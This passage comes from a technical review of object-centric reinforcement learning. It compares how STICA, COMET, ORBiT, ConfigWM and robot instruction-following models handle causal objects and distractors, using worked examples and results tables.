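Each attention layer multiplies its ordinary weights by these factors and rescales every row to add up to 1:

new attention = Norm( softmax(QKᵀ / √d) ⊙ W·G·Wᵀ ) · V

Q, K and V are the usual attention queries, keys and values, d is the dimension of a key vector, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

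Suppose the key's slot has a score of 0.9 and the ball's slot has a score of 0.1, and the decision token starts with an attention weight of 1/3 on itself and on each slot. Multiplying these weights by 1, 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.333, 0.300 and 0.033, which add up to 0.667. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, so the key has nine times the weight of the ball.

The factor between the two slots is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the scores were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that both objects belong to the same class. The factor from each slot to itself is 0.82, although a slot always belongs to the same class as itself.

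The factors carry little information about how objects affect one another. The factor between the key and the door is the same in both directions, even though the key opens the door and the door does nothing to the key. Two irrelevant objects with scores of 0.1 get a factor of 0.82, whether or not they ever interact. G is the same for every task, and the agent learns only the scores.

A low score also doesn't fully exclude an object. The network can offset a score of 0.1 by giving the ball more raw attention, and information about the ball can reach the decision through the key's slot. With equal raw attention in every layer, the ball contributes 5% to the decision token after one layer and 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.82, or about 15%, after two. After the ten layers in STICA's policy, its share would be 48%. This figure is only an illustration, because in a real network the raw attention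 is learned and each layer also passes on a copy of its input. If the scores were exactly 1 and 0, the ball's share would be zero at any depth.

### Results on Safety Gym

Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D navigation problems. The agent sees first-person images of 64 × 64 pixels. It has to reach a green cylinder in the goal tasks, and press a green button among yellow ones in the button tasks, where moving cubes get in its way. After each success, the cylinder moves or another button becomes the target. The agent earns small rewards for approaching the target and a further reward for reaching it. Both types of task come with two agent bodies, a point and a car, and two levels, the second with more objects.

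Safety Gym was designed to measure safety and records a cost for certain contacts, but Nishimoto and Matsubara counted only the rewards. The blue circles on the floor have no physical effect on the agent, so ignoring costs makes them pure distractors.

The table gives average returns over episodes of 1,000 steps, from three training runs of 100,000 steps per task. TWM, the transformer world model that STICA extends, does not divide the scene into objects.

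| Task | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, level 1 | 13.63 | 19.13 | 9.89 |
| Point, goal, level 2 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 8.87 |
| Car, goal, level 1 | 17.09 | 16.32 | 16.89 |
| Car, goal, level 2 | 18.27 | 15.30 | 17.25 |
| Point, button, level 1 | 11.52 | 4.01 | 2.79 |
| Point, button, level 2 | 5.97 | 4.16 | 0.23 |
| Car, button, level 1 | 9.65 | 5.20 | 3.79 |
| Car, button, level 2 | 9.25 | 3.87 | 7.40 |
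| **Mean** | **12.38** | **10.20** | **8.39** |

DreamerV3 clearly won the first task and tied the second. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that the first has so few objects that a single description of the whole scene may be enough. STICA's overall lead comes entirely from the button tasks, where it averaged 9.10 against DreamerV3's 4.31. On the four goal tasks, DreamerV3 was slightly ahead, with 16.10 against 15.66. This pattern fits the case for slots, since only the button tasks require the agent to pick out one object among several that differ from it mainly in colour. Model size doesn't explain the lead, because DreamerV3 had 50 million parameters and STICA about 35 million. But with only three runs per task, the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

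Nishimoto and Matsubara tested which parts of STICA mattered by removing them in turn on the two level-1 button tasks. An object-centric world model alone performed only marginally better than TWM. Policy and value networks that take the slots directly as input improved performance noticeably, the background vector improved it modestly, and the relevance scores improved it substantially.

The scores therefore help on these two tasks. The experiment doesn't cover the goal tasks, where STICA had no lead. It also doesn't completely isolate the effect of the scores, because removing the weighting also lets the slots read the decision token.

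### What trains the scores

Nishimoto and Matsubara define no separate loss for the scores. The world model has losses for reconstructing the image and predicting slots, rewards and episode ends, and the policy and value networks have the usual losses for choosing better actions and estimating values. Only the policy and value losses train the scores. If attention to the guard makes the value estimates more accurate, training raises the guard's score. If the ball adds only noise, training may lower its score, but no loss term directly rewards low scores.

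This process can't distinguish a cause from a reliable correlate. If the hidden timer controls both the guard and the lamp in every training episode, the lamp can get as high a score as the guard, just as it can enter an encoding trained to predict rewards. The imagined episodes don't help, because a world model trained on those episodes will generate new ones in which the lamp and the guard still change together.

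The main experiments could not expose such a mistake, because they use the same tasks for training and testing. The layout changes from episode to episode, but the target stays green and the obstacles keep their shapes and colours. An agent that relied on a correlate would score as well as one that relied on the cause.

Nishimoto and Matsubara show maps of the networks' attention as evidence that the scores pick out the right objects. In the examples, the value network attends only to the green target, while the policy also gives some attention to other objects. Without the scores, both spread their attention over many objects. The maps look sensible, but they don't quite match the definition of a causal object, because any yellow button can become the next target. Its position therefore affects later rewards, and a perfect estimate of value would depend on it.

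Like the saliency maps for CoinRun and Pong, attention can be a poor guide to what a network's output depends on. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this with a transformer that plans a car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed the objects one at a time and recorded how the plan changed. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They then ranked the objects by attention and picked out those above the first sharp drop.

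| Scene | Relevant object found, if there was one | Relevant objects found, if there were two | Single object picked out was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The first two columns of percentages use a lenient definition of a sharp drop and the last uses a strict one, so the two sets of figures don't come from a single rule. The planner's attention tended to go to the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not it affected the plan. In one scene, this vehicle was already leaving the intersection, and the method missed another vehicle that was crossing the car's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the planner focuses on the vehicle ahead because it learned by imitating an expert that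 sets its speed based on that vehicle.

The thresholds make attention look somewhat worse than it is, because a vehicle that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant. The planner also has no relevance scores, so the result doesn't directly apply to STICA. But researchers could run the same removal test on STICA's slots to see what its policy depends on, though this wouldn't show what affects the reward.

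### The same attention in a tree search

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) reuses STICA's attention in COMET (Causal Object-centric Model for Efficient Tree search), an agent that plans ahead. It is unrelated to the COMET of Dillies and colleagues, which extracts equations from a game's memory.

Before each action, the tree-search agent runs 50 simulations in its world model, spending more of them on actions that look promising. The number of visits N(a) to each action then gives the policy a target to imitate:

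target(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

With the temperature T at 0.25, each count is raised to the fourth power. If 30 simulations start by heading for the key and 20 by kicking the ball, the target probability of heading for the key is 30⁴ / (30⁴ + 20⁴), or about 84%.

Vakhitov and colleagues train the slot encoder on images collected by a random policy and freeze it before the agent learns the task, whereas STICA learns its slots along with the task. To keep each object in the same slot over time, some versions of the agent initialize slot attention on each image with the slots from the previous image. The world model combines the action with each slot separately, so a kick can change the ball's slot without changing the lamp's. Versions that predicted all the slots from a single action vector did poorly.

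The training loss covers the next slots, the reward, the policy and the value, and again has no term for the scores. Vakhitov and colleagues keep the name "causality scores" but describe them as "learned object-relevance weights rather than independently identified causal effects", which also fits STICA's scores.

The weighting also has a different effect here. The policy and value networks have only one attention layer each, so the decision token reads every slot once and the factors between slots, such as the 0.18 above, don't affect the decision. But before reaching these networks, the slots pass through two layers of ordinary attention, which can mix information between them. The key's slot may therefore already contain some information about the lamp, which a low score for the lamp's slot would not remove.

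Vakhitov and colleagues compared their agent with other object-centric agents and with UniZero, a tree-search agent that represents the scene as a whole. They used eight tasks and three training runs per task. Early in training, their agent had the highest score averaged over the tasks. It did best in simple 2D scenes where it had to find one target among distractors. It did worse at lifting and pushing a cube with a robot arm, probably because the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in one slot. Another object-centric agent, OCDreamer, handled these imperfect slots better.

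The agent also had no clear advantage in a task where it had to push a block to a goal. Vakhitov and colleagues attribute this to the chain of effects, in which the agent moves the block but earns the reward only when the block reaches the goal. They say their attention mechanism does not capture chains this deep.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The key in the room also affects the reward through a chain of events, yet it can still get a high score because holding it raises the value of a state and the decision token can read its slot directly. The agent needs a world model and value estimates good enough to connect the key with the later reward. Nishimoto and Matsubara also reported one of STICA's clearest leads on the same pushing task, which is part of the Object-Centric Visual RL benchmark. They compared STICA with different agents after far less training, so the two results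 don't contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that the attention formula causes the failure.

The slots may also be a cause. Near the end of one pushing episode, when the objects were close together, the encoder's slots stopped matching those from earlier steps, similar to the shifts Ferraro and colleagues found around contact. The scores also had errors. In one example from the same task, the value network gave the agent and the block high scores for most of the episode, then scored a piece of background higher near the end. In a shooting game where the agent and nearly all the monsters matter, a background slot also received a high score.

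## How agents perform with new distractors and altered scenes

STICA's relevance scores raised returns on tasks that were the same in training and testing. To find out whether an agent also performs well in a changed scene, researchers have to alter the scene after training and test the agent without training it further.

Researchers call agents robust for different reasons. An agent may learn faster or reach a higher score, as STICA did on the button tasks. It may cope with clutter that was present during training, as agents did with the masks from Interventional Boundary Discovery. Or it may transfer to scenes it has never seen, such as the new background videos in the VIBES tests. For example, testing an agent among the same ten lamps it trained with measures how well it copes with clutter, while testing it among ten after training with only one measures transfer. Only transfer directly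 tests the claim that relying on causal objects helps when the scene changes.

### More objects and unfamiliar colours

*An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Object-Centric Visual RL benchmark. In most of its tasks, the agent is a red ball that moves among coloured shapes. Depending on the task, it must reach a blue square, push a blue square into a corner, or find the odd one out among several shapes.

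Yoon and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning for two million steps and compared several ways of processing the image. SLATE, a variant of slot attention, had already learned from a million images of randomly placed shapes how to divide scenes into objects. A convolutional network (CNN), the standard network for images, learned from the rewards alone and did not divide the scene.

The training scenes in the reaching task contained three shapes besides the blue square. Yoon and colleagues call these shapes distractors, but they are causal objects, like the guard, because touching one ends the episode without a reward. The table shows how often the agents succeeded when the number of these shapes changed.

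| Other shapes in the test | SLATE | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| 3 (as in training) | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 90.7% | 91.0% |

Slots made no difference to transfer here. The result was similar in the pushing task, where adding a third shape to the two used in training lowered success from 74.7% to 70.0% with slots and from 71.3% to 69.3% with the CNN.

Slots helped agents learn in cluttered scenes. In a separate experiment, Yoon and colleagues seem to have trained new agents in scenes with five other shapes. The slot-based SLATE agent succeeded 95% of the time and the CNN agent 75%. The CNN agent trained with three shapes had succeeded 91% of the time in scenes with five, so the extra shapes apparently made the task harder to learn rather than harder to perform.

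The effect of new colours depended on the task. In the reaching and pushing tasks, Yoon and colleagues recoloured only the other shapes, for example from red to pink, and success stayed fairly stable. In the odd-one-out tasks, colour helps determine which object is the target, and new colours greatly reduced the success of every agent that had done better than chance. One agent received each object's true colour and shape as numeric codes instead of an image. Its success fell from almost 100% to 30% or less, probably because it had never learned what to do with the new codes.

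New shapes caused similar trouble. The agents had learned to find the odd one out among squares and triangles, and Yoon and colleagues replaced one or both of these with unfamiliar shapes:

| Input | Familiar shapes | One new shape | Two new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLATE | 95.0% | 55.7% | 44.7% |
| Slot attention, larger version | 93.0% | 82.0% | 57.3% |
| True properties as code numbers | 93.3% | 37.3% | 21.3% |
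| CNN | 20.7% | 21.3% | 24.7% |

The CNN's score stayed steady only because it never learned the task. The slot agents transferred better than the agent with perfect information about each object, but their success rates still fell substantially. Part of this drop came from the policy rather than from perception. In a related test where SLATE's encoder had seen the new shapes but the policy had not, the agent succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 53% when the shapes were new to both.

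Separating objects more cleanly did not lead to higher success in this benchmark. SLATE performed best overall, although it separated objects slightly less well than the other three slot methods. All four scored above 0.9 out of 1 on separation, so this fits the levelling-off that Nazirjonov and colleagues found.

### Object masks in altered Atari games

HackAtari is a collection of modified Atari games that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues built to test trained agents. Some versions change only colours, while others change the layout or how objects behave. For example, one version of Pong has an opponent, usually called the lazy enemy, that stands still while the ball approaches the agent.

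Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the normal games and tested them on such versions. All the agents learned by the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, but they received different inputs:

- the usual greyscale pixels
- an object vector, which lists the objects' positions and other properties as numbers
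- an object mask, which blacks out everything outside the boxes around the objects
- a binary mask, which also fills each box with plain white

The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Game | Pixels | Object vector | Object mask | Binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 91 | 86 | 93 | 93 |
| Boxing, new colours | 3 | 90 | 45 | 94 |
| Boxing, players swap sides | 57 | 36 | −6 | 41 |
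| Breakout | 153 | 34 | 218 | 214 |
| Breakout, red paddle | 8 | 45 | 18 | 229 |
| Pong | 15 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | −10 | −18 | 9 | 7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,073 | 2,579 | 4,293 | 4,264 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 366 | 463 | 405 | 546 |

None of the colour changes hurt agents that used binary masks, because these masks show every object as a white box whatever its colour. Object masks remove the background but keep the objects' colours, so they don't help when a causal object itself looks different. In Breakout, a red paddle ruined the agent's play almost as badly with object masks as with raw pixels.

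No input helped much in the second maze. The masks black out the maze's walls, which are causal because they determine where the player can go. The masked agents still did well in the normal game, presumably because they had learned the layout by playing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer evidence of this problem in River Raid, where the player flies along a river and crashes on hitting the banks. The object masks erased the banks, which are causal. The loss did not show in the normal game, where the masked agent scored 7,939 and the pixel agent 7,849. When the researchers changed the course of the river, the masked agent scored only 2,904 and the pixel agent 6,689.

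In Pong, the same experiments produced the opposite ranking. Every agent scored a perfect 21 in the normal game. Against the lazy enemy, the agent with object masks scored 20, the pixel agent −4, and the agent with object vectors −21. The last agent lost every point even though its input included the ball's exact position, so it had probably learned to follow the opponent's paddle, as pixel agents often do.

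Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masked agents relied on the ball because a convolutional network combines neighbouring parts of an image, and the ball meets the agent's paddle. But the pixel agent had the same kind of network, so masking must also contribute. The masks generally protected agents from changes in appearance but not from changes in how the games work, such as different car movements in Freeway.

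### Positions relative to an anchor

A list of objects usually gives their positions on the screen, although an agent's best action often depends on where objects are relative to one another. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe every object from the viewpoint of one chosen object, the anchor:

relative position = R · (object's position − anchor's position)

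relative velocity = R · (object's velocity − anchor's velocity)

R rotates the scene to match the direction the anchor faces. In the Atari games the anchor has no meaningful direction, so R changes nothing.

Suppose the agent is the anchor and stands at (3, 4), with the key at (5, 4). The key's relative position is (2, 0). If the whole room shifts ten units to the right, the agent is at (13, 4) and the key at (15, 4). The relative position is still (2, 0), so a policy that learned to fetch the key in one place doesn't have to relearn it in the other.

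Their agent, ORBiT, feeds these relative positions to a transformer that accepts any number of objects in any order. Derstroff and colleagues compared it with the same transformer using screen positions, simpler networks using either kind of position, and an agent that learns from pixels. All learned by reinforcement learning on 13 Atari games, with five training runs each. In the table, a normal score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player. The altered versions come from HackAtari, with one change for each of ten games.

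| Agent | Normal games | Loss in altered games | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBiT (transformer, relative) | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Simple network, relative | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |

Object input alone therefore doesn't make an agent robust. Both agents that received objects with screen positions scored below the pixel agent on the normal games, and their scores dropped far more in the altered ones. Their object information was perfect because it came from the games' memory, so poor perception cannot explain the result.

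Using relative positions accounted for the difference, but it did not clearly make agents more robust than using pixels. Derstroff and colleagues call ORBiT's 4% loss and the pixel agent's 7% loss comparable. ORBiT does better with shifted pictures because it subtracts the anchor's position, so the test mainly confirms that the subtraction works.

The percentages can also mislead. They average only the middle half of the results, so they largely leave out the worst failures. In Ms. Pac-Man, a new level reduced ORBiT's score from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466. Each loss is also relative to the agent's own normal score, so an agent can show a small loss and still score poorly. In the maze game Amidar, ORBiT's score fell only from 195 to 189 when the enemies changed, but the pixel agent scored about 590 in the altered version.

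Hiding the opponent in Pong lowered the score of the transformer with screen positions from 18 to −20, as one would expect if it followed the opponent's paddle. ORBiT was unaffected, and so was the pixel agent, which scored 17 with and without a visible opponent. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier seen deep networks fall to random play in the same test. It is unclear why the results differ, but they show that pixel agents do not always learn to follow the opponent's paddle. It is also unclear why relative positions prevented this, because they describe the opponent's paddle as simply as they describe the ball.

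### Ten distractors instead of five

Derstroff and colleagues also built a game called Tag to test agents with different numbers of distractors. The player chases a target around a square arena and earns a reward of 1 for each catch. Five distractors move the same way as the target and differ from it only in type. Unlike the shapes in Yoon and colleagues' reaching task, they have no effect on the player or the reward. The table gives the number of catches in 500 steps for agents trained with five distractors.

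| Distractors in the test | ORBiT | Transformer, screen positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 (as in training) | 22.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.5 |

ORBiT's score did not fall when the number of distractors doubled from five in training to ten. The extra distractors could have lowered it, because the network averages its final vectors over all objects. The target is one of nine objects with five distractors and one of 14 with ten, so a network that relied on the target's own vector would receive a weaker signal.

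The other transformer hardly learned the game, so its scores provide little evidence about robustness. A simple network with relative positions made 21.6 catches with five distractors, which suggests that ORBiT's high score in Tag comes mostly from the relative positions. That network has a fixed number of inputs, so it could not be used in the other tests.

ORBiT also had a lot of help. Each object came with a correct label, so the agent never had to recognise the target in an image, and the additional distractors were of a kind it already knew. The researchers also chose the anchor by hand, which amounts to telling the agent one of the objects that matter. The agent still made 20.7 catches with the target as anchor, but 1.4 with a landmark and 0.7 with a distractor. Derstroff and colleagues leave automatic anchor selection and imperfect object detection to future work.

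### Planning among moving distractors

Moving distractors are a particular problem for world models, which may try to predict the distractors' motion along with everything else. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to eight moving distractors to three tasks: steering a ball between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block to a goal, and moving a cube with a robot arm. In the first two tasks, each distractor was a recoloured copy of the target that repeated a movement from another recording. The distractors could not physically affect anything because the researchers pasted them into the images.

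Their model, ConfigWM, receives a short description of what matters, such as "red ball". Its encoder trains on pairs of images that show the same moment with and without distractors. It learns to predict the encoding of the clean image from the cluttered image and the description. Shen and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a second network to predict how each action changes the encoding. The model chooses actions by simulating many action sequences and searching for one that ends close to the encoding of a goal image. It learns from recordings without copying their actions or using rewards, so it relies on planning rather than imitation or reinforcement learning.

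The table compares ConfigWM with two other models. LeWM learns its encoder and its predictions together. DINOv2-WM is built like ConfigWM but uses a general-purpose image encoder and no description. The numbers in brackets are the success rates of random actions.

| Task | Model | No distractors | Eight, trained with eight | Eight, trained with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms (30%) | ConfigWM | 97% | 94% | 97% |
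| | LeWM | 100% | 41% | 50% |
| | DINOv2-WM | 98% | 53% | 41% |
| Push a block (4%) | ConfigWM | 49% | 36% | 37% |
| | LeWM | 81% | 6% | 3% |
| | DINOv2-WM | 59% | 4% | 2% |
| Move a cube (53%) | ConfigWM | 83% | 68% | 69% |
| | LeWM | 81% | 53% | 45% |
| | DINOv2-WM | 81% | 53% | 57% |

Training with distractors barely helped the competing methods. In the two rooms, LeWM even performed worse after training with eight distractors than with none. This makes sense because LeWM is trained to predict its own next encoding, an objective that doesn't distinguish the target from a copy.

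The last column shows that ConfigWM copes with a familiar kind of clutter, but it is little evidence about unfamiliar kinds. In ConfigWM, only the network that predicts the effects of actions trained without distractors. The encoder had already learned from 57 million image pairs, which included scenes with up to eight distractors. The competing methods received neither the clean images nor the description.

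In the cube task, Shen and colleagues fit in the distractors by dividing the image into a grid of separate scenes, so with four or more distractors the relevant scene fills only a ninth of the image. The rival agents fell to about the level of random actions as soon as one distractor appeared, perhaps partly because the relevant scene was smaller.

ConfigWM also did much worse than LeWM at pushing the block without distractors (49% against 81%). DINOv2-WM reached 59%, so much of this gap probably comes from using a frozen encoder rather than from filtering out objects.

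When Shen and colleagues gave ConfigWM a description of a distractor instead of the target, average success across the three tasks fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% achieved by random actions. ConfigWM therefore depends on a person to identify what matters. In the room example, the description might be "key", and the encoder would keep the guard only if the people who prepared the clean images had left him in. Shen and colleagues kept goals and objects that interact with the target, so a careful designer would keep the guard too.

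Shen and colleagues also trained encoders on real photographs, using an image editor to insert irrelevant objects. After this training, simple classifiers were worse at locating the inserted objects from the encodings, with average precision falling by 17.9 points, but found the relevant regions almost as well as before. The researchers did not test whether a robot would act better with these encoders.

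### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually learn by imitation, so they can pick up the same kinds of shortcuts as the driving network that relied on the brake light.

*Unmasking the Illusion* tests for such shortcuts with BeTTER, a benchmark of ten simulated tasks in 60 altered versions.

The full study, *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), covers the models π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5. In one task, the robot has to grasp one of two objects, so the other acts as a distractor. Every object and position had appeared in training, but the test combined them with the instructions in new ways. For example, the instruction to take the red object had always meant reaching down in training, but in the test the red object was on top.

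| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" (now on top) | "blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Guessing would give 50%, and GR00T's 5% is so far below this that the model must have learned a consistent rule. The researchers conclude that it treated "red" as a command to reach down. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction. π0.5 was closer to guessing and often stopped moving early. Because the robots could already perform all the movements, poor motor control is unlikely to explain these failures.

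In another task, the robot had to pack burgers and then fries. The models had learned to start on the fries when one burger was left, so when a test began with a single burger, they skipped it and went to the fries. The number of burgers had indicated progress in the demonstrations, much as the display on the wall indicated the expert's next action in the room.

Reinforcement learning can expose a robot to the results of such mistakes, but practice on real robots is slow and expensive. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took a vision-language-action model trained by imitation and trained it further by reinforcement learning inside a video world model. The world model needs only a starting image and an instruction. It generates a video of what the robot's actions would do, and a vision-language model gives a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.

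The robot makes eight attempts from the same image, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

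Sharma and colleagues can add distractors by editing the starting image, without recording a new demonstration for each scene. The table gives success rates on a real robot, with 50 attempts per task. It also includes a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator.

| Task | Imitation only | Simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
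| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Reinforcement learning in the world model greatly improved performance on the eggplant tasks. These comparisons are between learning methods, so they do not isolate the effect of distractors. Sharma and colleagues report that training with added distractors also improved performance on the real robot.

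### Selecting causal objects or varying the distractors

The main alternative to selecting causal objects is adding many different distractors during training, which can work without any special method. In the example with the blurred camera, the lamp indicated the correct end 95% of the time and the camera view 90%, so the best training policy followed the lamp. Suppose the designers disconnect the lamp in a fifth of the training rooms, so that it is right only half the time there. Following the lamp then succeeds in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of episodes, while following the view still succeeds in 90%, so ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the view.

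But the designers have to know that the lamp might mislead the agent. If they vary the wallpaper and leave the lamp connected, the agent will still follow the lamp. Adding more variety also has limits, as with the background videos in the Distracting Control Suite. LeWM's results show that exposure to distractors can fail completely when the training objective does nothing to make a model ignore them.

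Varied training has an advantage over a fixed mask when an object matters in some scenes but not in others. If some training rooms have a narrow doorway, the agent can learn to watch the ball there and ignore it elsewhere. An agent whose mask always removes the ball cannot learn this, just as the masked agents in River Raid could not see that the river had changed.

A fair comparison needs at least four agents: one that selects causal objects, one that trains with varied distractors, one that does both, and one that does neither. The agent that does both would show whether selection still helps once the distractors vary. The study by Shen and colleagues comes closest to this design, but the input to ConfigWM's encoder included distractors in every condition.

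All four agents should also receive the same information. ORBiT had correct labels and a hand-picked anchor, ConfigWM had descriptions and clean images, and SLATE had a million extra images. An agent trained on varied distractors could benefit from this information too. If only the selecting agent receives it, the comparison can't show how much selection helps beyond being told what matters.

The test scenes should contain kinds of distractors that neither the encoder nor the policy has seen, and researchers should report actual scores as well as percentage losses. They also need enough trials, since reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 85% one takes roughly 700 test episodes per agent, before allowing for differences between training runs. Some scenes should turn a former distractor into a causal object, such as a ball that now blocks a doorway, because otherwise an agent that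 ignores everything unfamiliar would look robust.
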